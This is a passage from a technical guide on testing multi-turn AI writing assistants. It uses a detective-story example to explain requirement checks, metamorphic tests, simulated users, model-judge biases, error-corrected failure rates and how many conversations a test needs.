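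Coming up with an idea before seeing the AI's takes effort, and writers may do better by skipping it. Independent raters gave higher creativity scores to metaphors based on AI ideas, so starting from AI ideas can benefit each writer even though it narrows the group's ideas. Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis argue in *Assistance, Not Usurpation* that assistants should refine ideas and leave the final choice to the user, but that gives little help to someone who has no idea to refine. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to ask for one rough idea, however bad, before offering several of its own.

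### Variety and consistency

Some remedies for unreliability make this problem worse. Lowering the temperature, for example, makes the most common idea appear even more often. Even outside creative work, the right balance between consistency and variety depends on the question. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues give the example of recommending a car. One person would probably give the same answer each time, while a group of people would name many different cars. An assistant that always recommends the same car is consistent, but everyone who asks gets the same opinion.

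A story assistant can separate the two aims, offering varied ideas and meeting the writer's requirements, by working in stages. It can suggest varied settings for the first scene, let the writer choose one, add that choice to the requirements, and then draft the scene. The builder should measure each stage separately. Suppose one assistant meets the requirements in 99% of drafts but has only 1.5 effective ideas for an opening, while another meets them in 90% and has 4 effective ideas. The builder should work on more varied suggestions for the first assistant and more careful drafting for the second.

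## Designing a test when there is no single right answer

A detective story has no single correct second chapter, so a tester can't grade an assistant's draft by comparing it with one. The tester can instead list the requirements a draft must meet, change something about the conversation, and check whether the assistant's draft still meets them.

### Writing the requirements

The first step is to sort the story's features into three groups. Some must stay fixed, such as the narrator's left hand. Some may vary freely, such as the weather or the length of a chapter. Others should vary from one conversation to the next, such as the settings the assistant suggests for a flat first scene. The second group is easy to overlook, but judges need it to know which differences between drafts to ignore.

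For the test, the user makes two more decisions. In turn 13 the widow becomes the murderer, and in turn 15 the ferry gets a new name. That gives five requirements:

| Requirement | Applies from | How to check it | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator is left-handed | Turn 3 | A model quotes each passage where the narrator uses one hand, and a person reviews the quotes | Does an injured left hand excuse using the right? |
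| The sister doesn't appear before chapter three | Turn 5 | A model quotes possible appearances, and a person reviews them | Does an unnamed woman with her key count? |
| The opening paragraph stays the same | Turn 9 | Software compares the characters | May a spelling mistake be corrected? |
| The widow could have committed the murder | Turn 13 | A person works through the timeline | Does an alibi count if it later proves false? |
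| The ferry has its new name everywhere | Turn 15 | Software searches for the old name | May an old sailor still use the former name? |

The last column prevents arguments after the results are in. It can also expose conflicting requirements. For example, if the approved opening paragraph contains the ferry's old name, no draft can satisfy both the third requirement and the fifth. A tester can catch this by trying to write a short draft by hand that meets all five.

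### Comparing two outputs

Software testers call the lack of an answer key the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing gets around it by running a program on two or more related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label. If they don't, the program has a fault, and the tester can tell without deciding which label is right.

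For a story, requiring identical outputs would be far too strict, because two good drafts may not share a single sentence. The tester has to compare one feature at a time. If f(x) is the draft that results from conversation x, and g picks out a feature such as the narrator's hand, then an invariance test checks whether

g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))

where x′ is a changed conversation that shouldn't affect that feature. A directional test uses a change that should affect the feature in a known way. If the user decides late in the story that the narrator is right-handed after all, g should switch from left to right while the other four requirements still hold. Both terms come from CheckList, a method for testing language software published in 2020.

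These tests need no answer key, so they are easy to run in bulk. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 of them on three models, using 36 relations, in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a model will pass this test if it makes the same false statement in every version, so the tester should also check each draft directly against the requirement.

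The other weakness is that two single runs can differ by chance. If an assistant gets the hand right in 90% of runs, whatever the user does, then pairing one run of the original conversation with one run of the changed conversation will give one right and one wrong result in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. The tester should therefore compare success rates over repeated runs.

### Choosing what to change

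Each change needs an expected result that the tester writes down before running it:

| Change | In the detective story | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | "No sister till ch. 3" replaces a full sentence | All five requirements hold |
| Reorder | The user mentions the sister before the left hand | All five hold |
| Delay a fact | The rule about the sister comes in turn 11, after she has appeared in chapter one | She leaves the early chapters |
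| Correct a fact | The user makes the narrator right-handed | The hand changes throughout and the other four hold |
| Propose and withdraw | The user considers a right-handed narrator, then decides against it | All five hold |
| Contradict | The user has the narrator sign with the right hand, without mentioning the earlier decision | The assistant points out the conflict or asks about it |
| Digress | The user spends ten turns on ferry timetables | All five hold |
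| Lengthen | The story runs to 40 turns with no new requirements | All five hold |

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and software commands, each in four matched versions. Performance suffered most when the user suggested a change and then withdrew it. In one task, the user is buying four bags for a total of $300, then suggests buying two. The answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the change, but remains $300 if the user rejects it.

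| Version of the conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 55.4% |
| Two clarifying questions from the user | 51.0% |
| Change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

When models got everything in one message, the changed tasks were about as hard as the originals, with 90.9% solved compared with 91.7%. After four rejected proposals, accuracy was 20.8 points below the unchanged version in the four models shown, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the answer contained the rejected value.

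These tasks have right answers, so the losses may not be the same size in fiction, but the test design still applies. If a test includes only accepted corrections, an assistant that adopts whatever the user mentioned last will score well. Adding a rejected proposal reveals whether the assistant is doing this.

Chen and colleagues also used three rules for choosing a change, and these rules work well for stories. The change should affect only one requirement, leave no doubt about what replaces what, and have a result that the tester can check. For example, making the narrator right-handed meets all three rules, while making the narrator "less like my uncle" breaks at least two.

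Test designers also need to plan when the user states and corrects each requirement. The method in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) works backward from the final set of requirements. It assigns each correction to a turn, makes sure the value to be corrected appears earlier, and delays the remaining facts where possible. For digressions, *MT-OSC* (2026) uses repeated messages, filler, and unnecessary messages related to the task. The related messages are probably the hardest for a story assistant, because a question about ferry timetables could be part of the plot.

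### Choosing a partner for the assistant

Someone or something has to play the user, and the choice limits what the test can show:

| Partner | What the test can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The effect of one change when all other user messages stay the same | Whether the assistant makes good use of answers to its questions |
| Simulated user | How conversations develop over many runs when the partner responds | How real people would respond |
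| Two models with divided information | Whether the necessary facts get across | Whether a person would find the help useful |
| People | How the work goes for those who take part | Rare failures, unless many people take part |

A script works only if its messages make sense whatever the assistant has written. "Rename the ferry" is safe, but "make the quarrel angrier" fails if the draft has no quarrel. A script is also unfair to an assistant that asks a sensible question if the next message ignores it. Logs of real conversations have the same limitation because, as *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* explains, they can't show how the user would have replied if the assistant had asked a question instead of answering.

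A test can use a simulated user that replies to the assistant. This user is usually a language model prompted with a role, facts that the assistant doesn't have, and an instruction to reveal those facts gradually. In one travel-planning test described in the same article, the hidden facts included a budget of $6,300 and a taste for Mexican and Indian food.

### How simulated users differ from people

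Models trained as assistants are overly helpful when they play users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People sent short messages more often than GPT-4o did (29% of messages, against 1%) and were polite less often (15%, against 49%). They were also more likely to complain when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions.

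A different approach is to train a model on what users write. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. It varied its opening messages about as much as people do and was much better than GPT-4o at recognizing when a real user would have stopped. GPT-4o also stopped acting like the user more often. When an assistant claimed not to know the answer to the simulated user's question, GPT-4o supplied the answer itself in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

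The assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. On 65 programming and mathematics tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that the lower score is more realistic.

That conclusion is doubtful, because a simulated user can also lower the score by playing its part badly. UserLM-8b conveyed less of the necessary information than GPT-4o did, and it more often added demands that weren't part of the task. In the customer-service study, it sometimes introduced itself as the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rated its resemblance to real users at 62 out of 100. The best simulated user scored 76, and one group of people scored 93 when compared with another. They attribute the agent's lower success rate with UserLM-8b to that model's difficulty following complex role instructions.

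Better prompts aren't a reliable solution either. In a small trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5-mini. Some of its behavior became more lifelike, but its overall rating fell from 70.9 to 64.6. None of these studies tested fiction, and Naous and colleagues name creative writing as a field that still requires working with human experts.

### Validating a simulated user

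A simulated user can sound natural and still be useless for testing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asked two agents for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". A simulated user in a story test would make the same mistake if it asked for a chapter and praised an outline.

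They propose checking simulated users at three levels, which a story tester could adapt as follows:

1. **Rankings.** Do conversations with the simulated user put several assistants in the same order as conversations with people?
2. **Overall behavior.** Do simulated and real users write messages of similar length, correct the assistant about equally often, and react similarly to its errors?
3. **Individual conversations.** Does each simulated user keep the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents?

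The second level requires many conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, warns that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns across them. For example, a population of users who are polite half the time is not believable, even though any single polite message is.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the validation methods. They gave simulated users ten defects, such as pursuing a different goal, approving broken work or favoring one agent, and checked whether each method's scores fell. Four earlier methods detected at most six of the ten. Their new method detected all ten, but they had also designed the defects.

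Detecting a defect on average is also much easier than identifying which conversations have it. At a threshold that let through 5% of the defective conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound simulated ones. A builder can therefore use these scores to choose between simulated users but shouldn't rely on them to filter individual conversations.

In a comparison of six simulated users on 351 real sessions, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users. Accurate ranking matters more to a builder choosing between two assistants, while realistic behavior matters more to one looking for new kinds of failure.

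The planted-defect method is also an easy way to check a story test. The tester can instruct the simulated user to approve any chapter, even if the sister appears too early, and see whether the validation score drops. If it doesn't, a high score is weak evidence of the simulated user's quality. The tester should then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend, and check whether the main conclusions hold.

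A stress test can use deliberately difficult simulated users, as long as their goals remain ones a real user could have. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach.

### Two models with divided information

Another way to test collaboration is to give each partner only part of what the pair needs. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, had pairs of GPT-4o models solve four kinds of puzzle by exchanging messages. It gave each pair up to 30 turns and ran each puzzle 100 times.

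| Puzzle | What is divided | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | One model sees a sequence of four abstract symbols and the other has to reproduce it | 34% |
| Map | One sees the map and the other moves | 55% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Scenes | Each sees a version of a picture with two different objects missing | 80% |

To find out what went wrong, GPT-4o listed the errors in every conversation, including the successful ones, and described each in general terms without mentioning maps or symbols. Hernandez and Wilson converted the 1,621 descriptions into embeddings and used a clustering program to group similar ones. They cut the result into three groups and split each in two:

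- **Perception (12% of errors):** misreading the picture, or reasoning badly about space.
- **Adaptation (36%):** losing track of what the pair has tried, or ignoring feedback.
- **Coordination (52%):** failing to verify progress, or communicating unclearly.

The researchers chose the number of groups, so the data don't show that collaboration fails in exactly six ways. The most common errors weren't the most harmful. Failures to verify progress appeared in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of unsuccessful ones. Ignored feedback appeared in only 22% of successful conversations but 79% of unsuccessful ones, so it is the better problem to fix first.

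Adding six instructions based on these groups, such as one to change strategy after two failures, raised the success rate from 60.5% to 70.5%. However, the experiment tested a single older model and involved no people, and every puzzle had a right answer.

The design can still be useful for fiction. A tester could tell only the simulated user that the widow is the murderer, and give only the assistant a ferry timetable showing that the last boat leaves at ten. A workable alibi depends on both facts. The tester can then check whether each fact reached the other partner and whether the alibi fits both, without deciding which alibi is best.

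### Combining several kinds of evidence

Even a well-designed set of conversations can't show everything through one measure. In the DARPA program described earlier, the MITRE team combined four methods:

- **Logs.** Evaluators marked each machine response as helpful or unhelpful and identified the hallmarks responsible. Some judgments required only one exchange, while others required the whole conversation and the state of the shared work.
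- **Surveys.** Participants rated statements such as "I was able to communicate successfully in a way that was comfortable", which nobody can judge from a log.
- **Outside review.** People who hadn't taken part rated the finished stories.
- **Direct tests.** Evaluators tried specific abilities themselves, typically with five to ten prepared messages for each one.

In most of the user studies, MITRE's evaluators devised the activities and kept them from the developers until the test. For Bob, the biology system, five researchers instead spent about an hour on questions from their own work, which made them better judges of whether an answer was useful.

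In a test of an early story-writing system, people wrote ten-sentence stories based on a cartoon, either alone or with the system's suggestions. Outside reviewers rated the creativity of the solo stories at 4.87 on a seven-point scale and the assisted ones at 4.84, a difference well within chance (p = 0.88). Kozierok and colleagues concluded that the results didn't show that working with the system led to a better product.

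Surveys and logs from another story system produced different results. Of 100 survey responses, 48 agreed that working with the system had led to a better product and 32 disagreed. According to the logs, writers accepted only about 4% of its suggestions, yet 91% of the stories contained some of its text. The two systems differed, so these results don't contradict each other. But a team with only the survey would have known what writers thought of their stories, but not whether readers agreed.

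For the detective story, evaluators can check the logs to see whether the five requirements were met, ask the writer in a survey whether they still felt in control of the plot, and have outside readers compare chapters without knowing which assistant helped. Direct tests suit narrow questions, such as how the assistant responds to "make her angrier" when the scene has two women.

### A plan for 600 conversations

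The following plan puts these choices together:

1. **Write 20 story premises.** Give each one five requirements like those above: a fact, a rule about timing, a finished paragraph, a condition on the plot and a new name. Keep five premises from the developers until the final test.
2. **Write a 20-turn script for each premise.** Make sure that every user message fits any reasonable draft. If the assistant asks a question, a small model answers from a sheet of facts and the script then continues.
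3. **Make six changed versions of each script.** Use rephrasing, a delayed fact, a correction, a withdrawn proposal, a digression and a longer session. Reordering overlaps with the delayed fact, and contradictions work better in a separate test with a partner who can respond freely.
4. **Have a person read all 120 changed scripts.** Each should contain the intended change and no other.
5. **Run each version five times.** This gives 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 conversations. Run the unchanged scripts five times as well, for another 20 × 5 = 100.
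6. **Check each requirement when it first applies, halfway through and at the end.** The final check alone involves 700 × 5 = 3,500 judgments. Software can make the 1,400 that concern finished paragraphs and new names, which leaves 2,100 for models and people.
7. **Have ten people write stories of their own with the assistant.** Ten sessions can reveal problems that no script included, though a failure that affects one conversation in 20 would be absent from all ten about 60% of the time.

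Suppose the assistant describes the narrator's hand correctly at the end of 92 of the 100 unchanged conversations, 90 of the 100 with a digression, and 71 of the 100 with a withdrawn proposal. The builder should first look at how the assistant handles rejected ideas. Because the 100 conversations in each group come from only 20 premises, they provide less information than 100 unrelated stories would, so the difference deserves less confidence.

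### Common design errors

Some tests present unrelated tasks as a conversation. If the user asks for a limerick, then a villain's name, then a translation, the assistant can do well without remembering anything. A simple check is to send the final request alone. If the assistant meets the requirements just as often without the earlier turns, the test measures how well it handles single requests.

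Sessions that are too short miss decline, as the document-editing experiment showed. Establishing the detail about the left hand in turn 3 and checking it in turn 4 would reveal very little.

A test must also give the model a chance to break the requirement. If the narrator never picks anything up, every draft passes the left-hand test. The script should call for a scene in which the narrator handles a revolver or signs something, and the tester should exclude drafts that still give no evidence either way. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues likewise exclude cases that give no evidence when they score whether a simulated user applies the original user's standards.

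Simulated users often give too much help. In the same study, one identified a programming error and proposed the fix, while the real user had only described what was going wrong on the screen. A simulated writer might add "remember, the narrator is left-handed" to every message, so the assistant never has to keep track of it. Searching the user's messages for repeated requirements will catch this.

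Rephrasing a prompt can accidentally change a requirement. "The sister must not appear before chapter three" is a rule, but "try to keep the sister back for a while" is a preference. An assistant that brings her into chapter two when given the second wording hasn't necessarily failed, and counting it as a failure would make the assistant look more sensitive to wording than it is.

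## Scoring the results and choosing the number of trials

A builder has to turn the 600 planned test conversations into a result such as "12% of the stories break a requirement". That figure's reliability depends on who checked the drafts, how often the checker was wrong, and how much independent information the 600 conversations contain, since they come from only 20 premises.

### What code, model judges and people should check

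Code should check everything it can, such as finished paragraphs and new names, because it costs little to run and applies the same rule every time. Model judges can look for failures whose wording varies too much for a simple search, such as a revolver in the wrong hand. People should settle uncertain cases, check the logic of the plot and judge whether a chapter is good.

It is often worth writing more scoring code than seems necessary. DELEGATE-52, the document-editing experiment described earlier, has separate scoring code for each of its 52 domains. Laban and colleagues used 9,851 edited documents to test whether a generic measure could have replaced this code. They tried measures of shared wording, embedding comparisons, and a GPT 5.4 judge that rated how well the meaning was preserved from 0 to 100. They report that the generic measures explained at most 25% of the variance in the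 domain-specific scores. The judge did best, with a rank correlation of 0.474, which is about 22% when squared.

However, that limit applies only to the harder half of the documents, where the edited version was about as long as the original. The judge's correlation across all the documents was higher, at 0.634, or about 40% of the variance, because any method can detect the damage when half the text is missing. Some of the remaining gap may also come from mistakes in the scoring code.

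Scoring code works best when it is written for the task. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) found that programs for rating search results matched model judges only when a capable model wrote new ones for each topic. For a story test, each premise could have a short program that lists that story's finished paragraphs and old names.

### How well model judges agree with people

Judges do best on narrow questions about something visible in the text. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labeled 100 stories for six features, including genre, tone and whether the story followed the prompt. The judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 91.6%. In *PRBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 checked professional advice against criteria written by experts. Its agreement with experts (kappa 0.605) was about the same as the experts' agreement with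 each other (0.589).

Agreement is lower when the judge assesses a whole conversation. In *ToolTurns*, kappa was 0.68 for whether an agent had completed its task but 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, it was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. That judge still ranked systems correctly in 84.3% of the pairs that people had rated significantly differently. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to compare two assistants even when its score for a single conversation is unreliable.

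Model judges are least reliable at deciding which of two stories is better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes 1,800 pairs of creative texts, chosen so that neither text had obvious errors or was much longer than the other. Fourteen general-purpose models agreed with trained annotators' preferences in 53.9% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on a sample of the same pairs and found accuracies of about 51% to 64%. GPT-5.2 was near the bottom of that range.

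A small model trained to reason about two replies before choosing one was much more accurate, at 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones. A builder who needs automatic quality scores should consider such a judge, but should first test it on the kind of writing it will score, because accuracy varied widely between genres.

### Order, length, style and instructions

A judge comparing two drafts may favor the one it sees first. Chen and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picked the first text would score 50%. A tester can do the same and treat a pair as undecided if the verdict changes with the order.

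Judges may also reward length and detail. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared people's ratings of 100 human-written and 100 AI-written stories with those of a model judge. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration, while people's were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. On the human-written stories, the judge's ratings for surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's (a rank correlation of 0.01). To check for a length bias, a tester can add a paragraph of harmless description to a draft and see whether its score rises.

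The same study found that its model judge strongly preferred AI-written text. People rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so its scores couldn't have distinguished the five models that wrote them. The experiment used only one judge, an open-weight model, but *LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar bias in reviews of scientific literature. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a model judge rated them 310 on a chess-style scale and rated GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490.

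Small changes to the instructions can also affect how well a judge performs. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, asked a judge how closely a model's reply matched the content of a human-written one. The judge's yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, which fell to 0.23 when it also had to explain each answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47% to 71% on research reports but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the content of scientific surveys. The tester should settle the judge's instructions before the main test and try a second wording on a sample of drafts.

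The instructions must also give the judge a place to record each kind of failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed assistant that took coffee orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The judge often detected such problems, but it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In a larger set, it filed 113 of 114 notes about faulty carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The check that could block a release also didn't use those scores. A story judge that can score only style, plot and helpfulness could similarly misfile an error about the narrator's left hand.

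### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can agree with human raters most of the time and still miss every failure. If 5% of drafts are failures, a judge that passes every draft agrees with the raters 95% of the time. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a judge and human raters gave identical scores to 86.7% of one system's replies, but kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the scores were high. The tester should therefore report both the share of failures the judge catches and the share of sound drafts it passes.

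These rates also make it possible to correct the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and clears 95% of sound drafts, so its false alarm rate is 5%. If it flags 14% of the 600 final drafts, the estimated failure rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%. The expected counts are:

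| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed drafts | 58 | 14 | 72 |
| Sound drafts | 26 | 502 | 528 |
| Total | 84 | 516 | 600 |

Nearly a third of the flags are false alarms, so a person should read a flagged draft before treating it as an example of failure.

The 12% is uncertain because both the test and the judge's error rates come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these sources of uncertainty. Without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

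√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + r² c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − a)

Here f is the flagged rate, r the corrected rate, a the false alarm rate and c the catch rate. The judge scored n drafts. To measure its errors, people labeled m₀ drafts as sound and m₁ as failed. If people labeled 176 sound and 24 failed drafts in an earlier test of the same assistant, the 95% interval is 12% ± 5.9 percentage points. Treating the judge as perfect would give 14% ± 2.8 points, a narrower interval centered on the wrong rate.

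Using people's verdicts directly may be better. If people read 200 randomly chosen drafts from the current test and found failures in 12%, the interval would be ± 4.5 points, narrower than the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. No judge was accurate enough to make the corrected result more precise than a result from the same number of human labels, although a judge was on an easier benchmark. The correction is most useful when a builder runs many tests with one judge and can't have people label drafts every time.

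Correcting two assistants' scores with judge error rates measured on only one of them can reverse their ranking. Suppose assistant A fails in 12% of conversations and assistant B in 16%, but B writes more smoothly, so the judge catches 80% of A's failures and only 50% of B's. The judge flags 14% of A's drafts and 12.2% of B's. Correcting both with the rates measured on A gives 12% for A and 9.6% for B, so the worse assistant appears better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal when comparing two models' answers to test questions. People should therefore label drafts from both assistants to measure the judge's error rates on each.

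Fiedler also warns against correcting a weak judge's results. The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. If that difference is only 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate moves the result by ten percentage points. The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing, as in the coffee example. With the rates above, it would then give an impossible failure rate of −6.7%.

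### When expert readers disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled their disagreements. That is reasonable when scoring whether the narrator uses the left hand, once the tester has decided whether an injury excuses using the right, but not when scoring the quality of a chapter.

In Subasic and colleagues' data, all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The judge matched the raters' most common score on a five-point scale 63% of the time when all five agreed and 34% of the time when only two did. Some of a judge's apparent error is therefore disagreement among people, since no judge can match every rater when the raters differ.

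Experts may disagree because their tastes differ or because of noise, such as tiredness or careless reading. To separate the two, a tester can show the experts some of the same pairs a few weeks later. If two editors each repeat 90% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 55%, their tastes are stable but different. If they each repeat only 60%, their ratings are mostly noise, and the tester needs more ratings or clearer questions.

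Averaging scores hides differences in taste. A mean of 5 out of 10 could come from ten readers who all found a chapter mediocre, or from five who loved it and five who hated it. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict individual experts' judgments of stories instead of one shared verdict. For a writing assistant that serves many kinds of author, the spread of opinion may matter more than the average.

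A story test should report results from trained writers and ordinary readers separately, because a literary agent and someone choosing a book for a train journey may want different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used separate panels of 28 trained writers and 131 ordinary readers, without telling them which texts were AI-generated.

### How many conversations are enough

If a failure never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With n = 300, this upper limit is about 1%, because a failure with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of never occurring in 300 trials.

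Comparing two assistants usually takes more conversations than ruling out a common failure:

| Aim | Independent conversations |
|---|---|
| Rule out a failure rate above 5%, if no failure occurs | 60 |
| Rule out a rate above 1%, if no failure occurs | 300 |
| Distinguish a rate of 10% from 20% | About 200 per assistant |
| Distinguish a rate of 10% from 15% | About 680 per assistant |

The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

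The 600 planned conversations aren't independent, because 30 come from each premise. A premise with a complicated alibi may cause trouble in all 30. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual adjustment, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of conversations per premise and ρ is the correlation between results from the same premise. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, and the 600 conversations carry as much information about the overall failure rate as 600 / 3.9 ≈ 154 independent ones. The correlation makes a big difference:

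| Correlation within a premise | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 245 |
| 0.1 | 154 |
| 0.3 | 62 |
| 1 | 20 |

Using 154 instead of 600 in the standard error formula widens the interval around the 12% from ±5.9 to ±8.6 points.

Adding premises helps far more than adding conversations per premise. With 20 premises and a correlation of 0.1, doubling the test from 600 to 1,200 conversations raises the equivalent number of independent conversations only from 154 to 174. Spreading the original 600 over 50 premises, with 12 conversations each, raises it to 286. The standard methods also need at least about 50 groups to work properly. According to *GYROval*, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups.

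Software can estimate the uncertainty without a value for ρ by repeatedly drawing whole premises at random and recalculating the result. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled 82 papers this way 10,000 times while varying the judge's error rates. Resampling also becomes less reliable with few premises. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that explicitly represents the groups. In its simulations, only this method gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

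Grouping is less of a problem when comparing changed scripts with unchanged ones, because a difficult premise affects both. The tester can calculate the difference for each premise and average the 20 differences. In the earlier example, the assistant got the narrator's hand right in 92 of 100 unchanged conversations and 71 of 100 with a withdrawn proposal. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the 21-point drop is about 9 to 33 points.

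Six kinds of change and five requirements give 30 such comparisons. Even if no change had an effect, one or two of the 30 would probably look significant at the 5% level. The tester should name the most important comparison in advance and adjust the rest. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/30, the next below 0.05/29, and so on.

### Bad runs and whole conversations

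An average doesn't show the rare, severe failures that caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one severe failure in 38.1% of its runs and none in the rest, but its final average of 80.9 could also have come from moderate damage to every document. A report should include the 10th percentile of any graded scores, which the earlier measure of unreliability also uses. Five runs of a script are too few to estimate that percentile, so the tester can pool the 30 conversations from each premise or report the worst premise.

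A report should also give failure rates per reply and per conversation. Because failures cluster, a reader can't reliably calculate one from the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a severe failure in 6.5% of first round trips. If each of the ten round trips had the same independent risk, 49% of its runs would have had a severe failure, but only 38.1% did. The rate per reply helps a developer find where failures occur, while the rate per conversation is closer to what a writer experiences.

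### A template for reporting a result

This example uses invented results for the planned test:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Name and version of the assistant, its settings and tools, and the test dates |
| Test | 600 scripted conversations from 20 premises, with six kinds of change and five runs of each |
| Failure | The final draft breaks at least one of its five requirements |
| Checking | Code, then a named model judge that caught 80% of failures and cleared 95% of sound drafts in an earlier test of this assistant |
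| Failures per conversation | 14% flagged, 12% after correction (95% interval 3% to 21%, allowing for shared premises) |
| Failures per reply | 2% flagged, not corrected |
| Worst premise | 11 of 30 conversations flagged |
| Main comparison | A withdrawn proposal lowered accuracy on the narrator's hand by 21 points (95% interval 9 to 33) |
| Quality | Four of six editors preferred these drafts to the previous version's, and two preferred the old ones |
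| Exclusions | 14 drafts that never showed which hand the narrator used, left out of the main comparison |

This result would not justify the following claims:

- **"The assistant fails in 12% of real stories."** The scripts contain deliberate difficulties, and real writers bring others.
- **"It is better than a rival that fails in 15%."** Both assistants would have to take the same test, with the judge's errors measured on each.
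- **"It never changes a finished paragraph."** Even if no paragraph changed in 600 conversations, the true rate could be about 2% if results within a premise had a correlation of 0.1.
- **"It writes good stories."** A dull chapter can meet all five requirements, and six editors are too few to speak for readers in general.
- **"It is equally reliable for travel plans."** Every premise in the test was a story.
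- **"The next version will do as well."** A new model can change both the assistant's failures and the judge's ability to catch them.

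## Training models for long collaboration

Developers who can retrain a model can try to change the tendencies that cause these failures instead of working around them. Assistants usually learn from ratings of single replies, which favor answers that look complete. Several research teams have instead trained models on how a whole conversation turns out.

### Why rating single replies encourages guessing

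In the earlier example, a user asks for an ending before choosing a murderer. Reply A is a polished ending that blames the widow, and reply B asks who did it. A rater who sees only these replies will probably prefer A, because B contains no ending. The problem with A appears later, when the user rejects the widow as the murderer and the assistant has to rework the plot. Training on many such ratings teaches the model to guess instead of asking.

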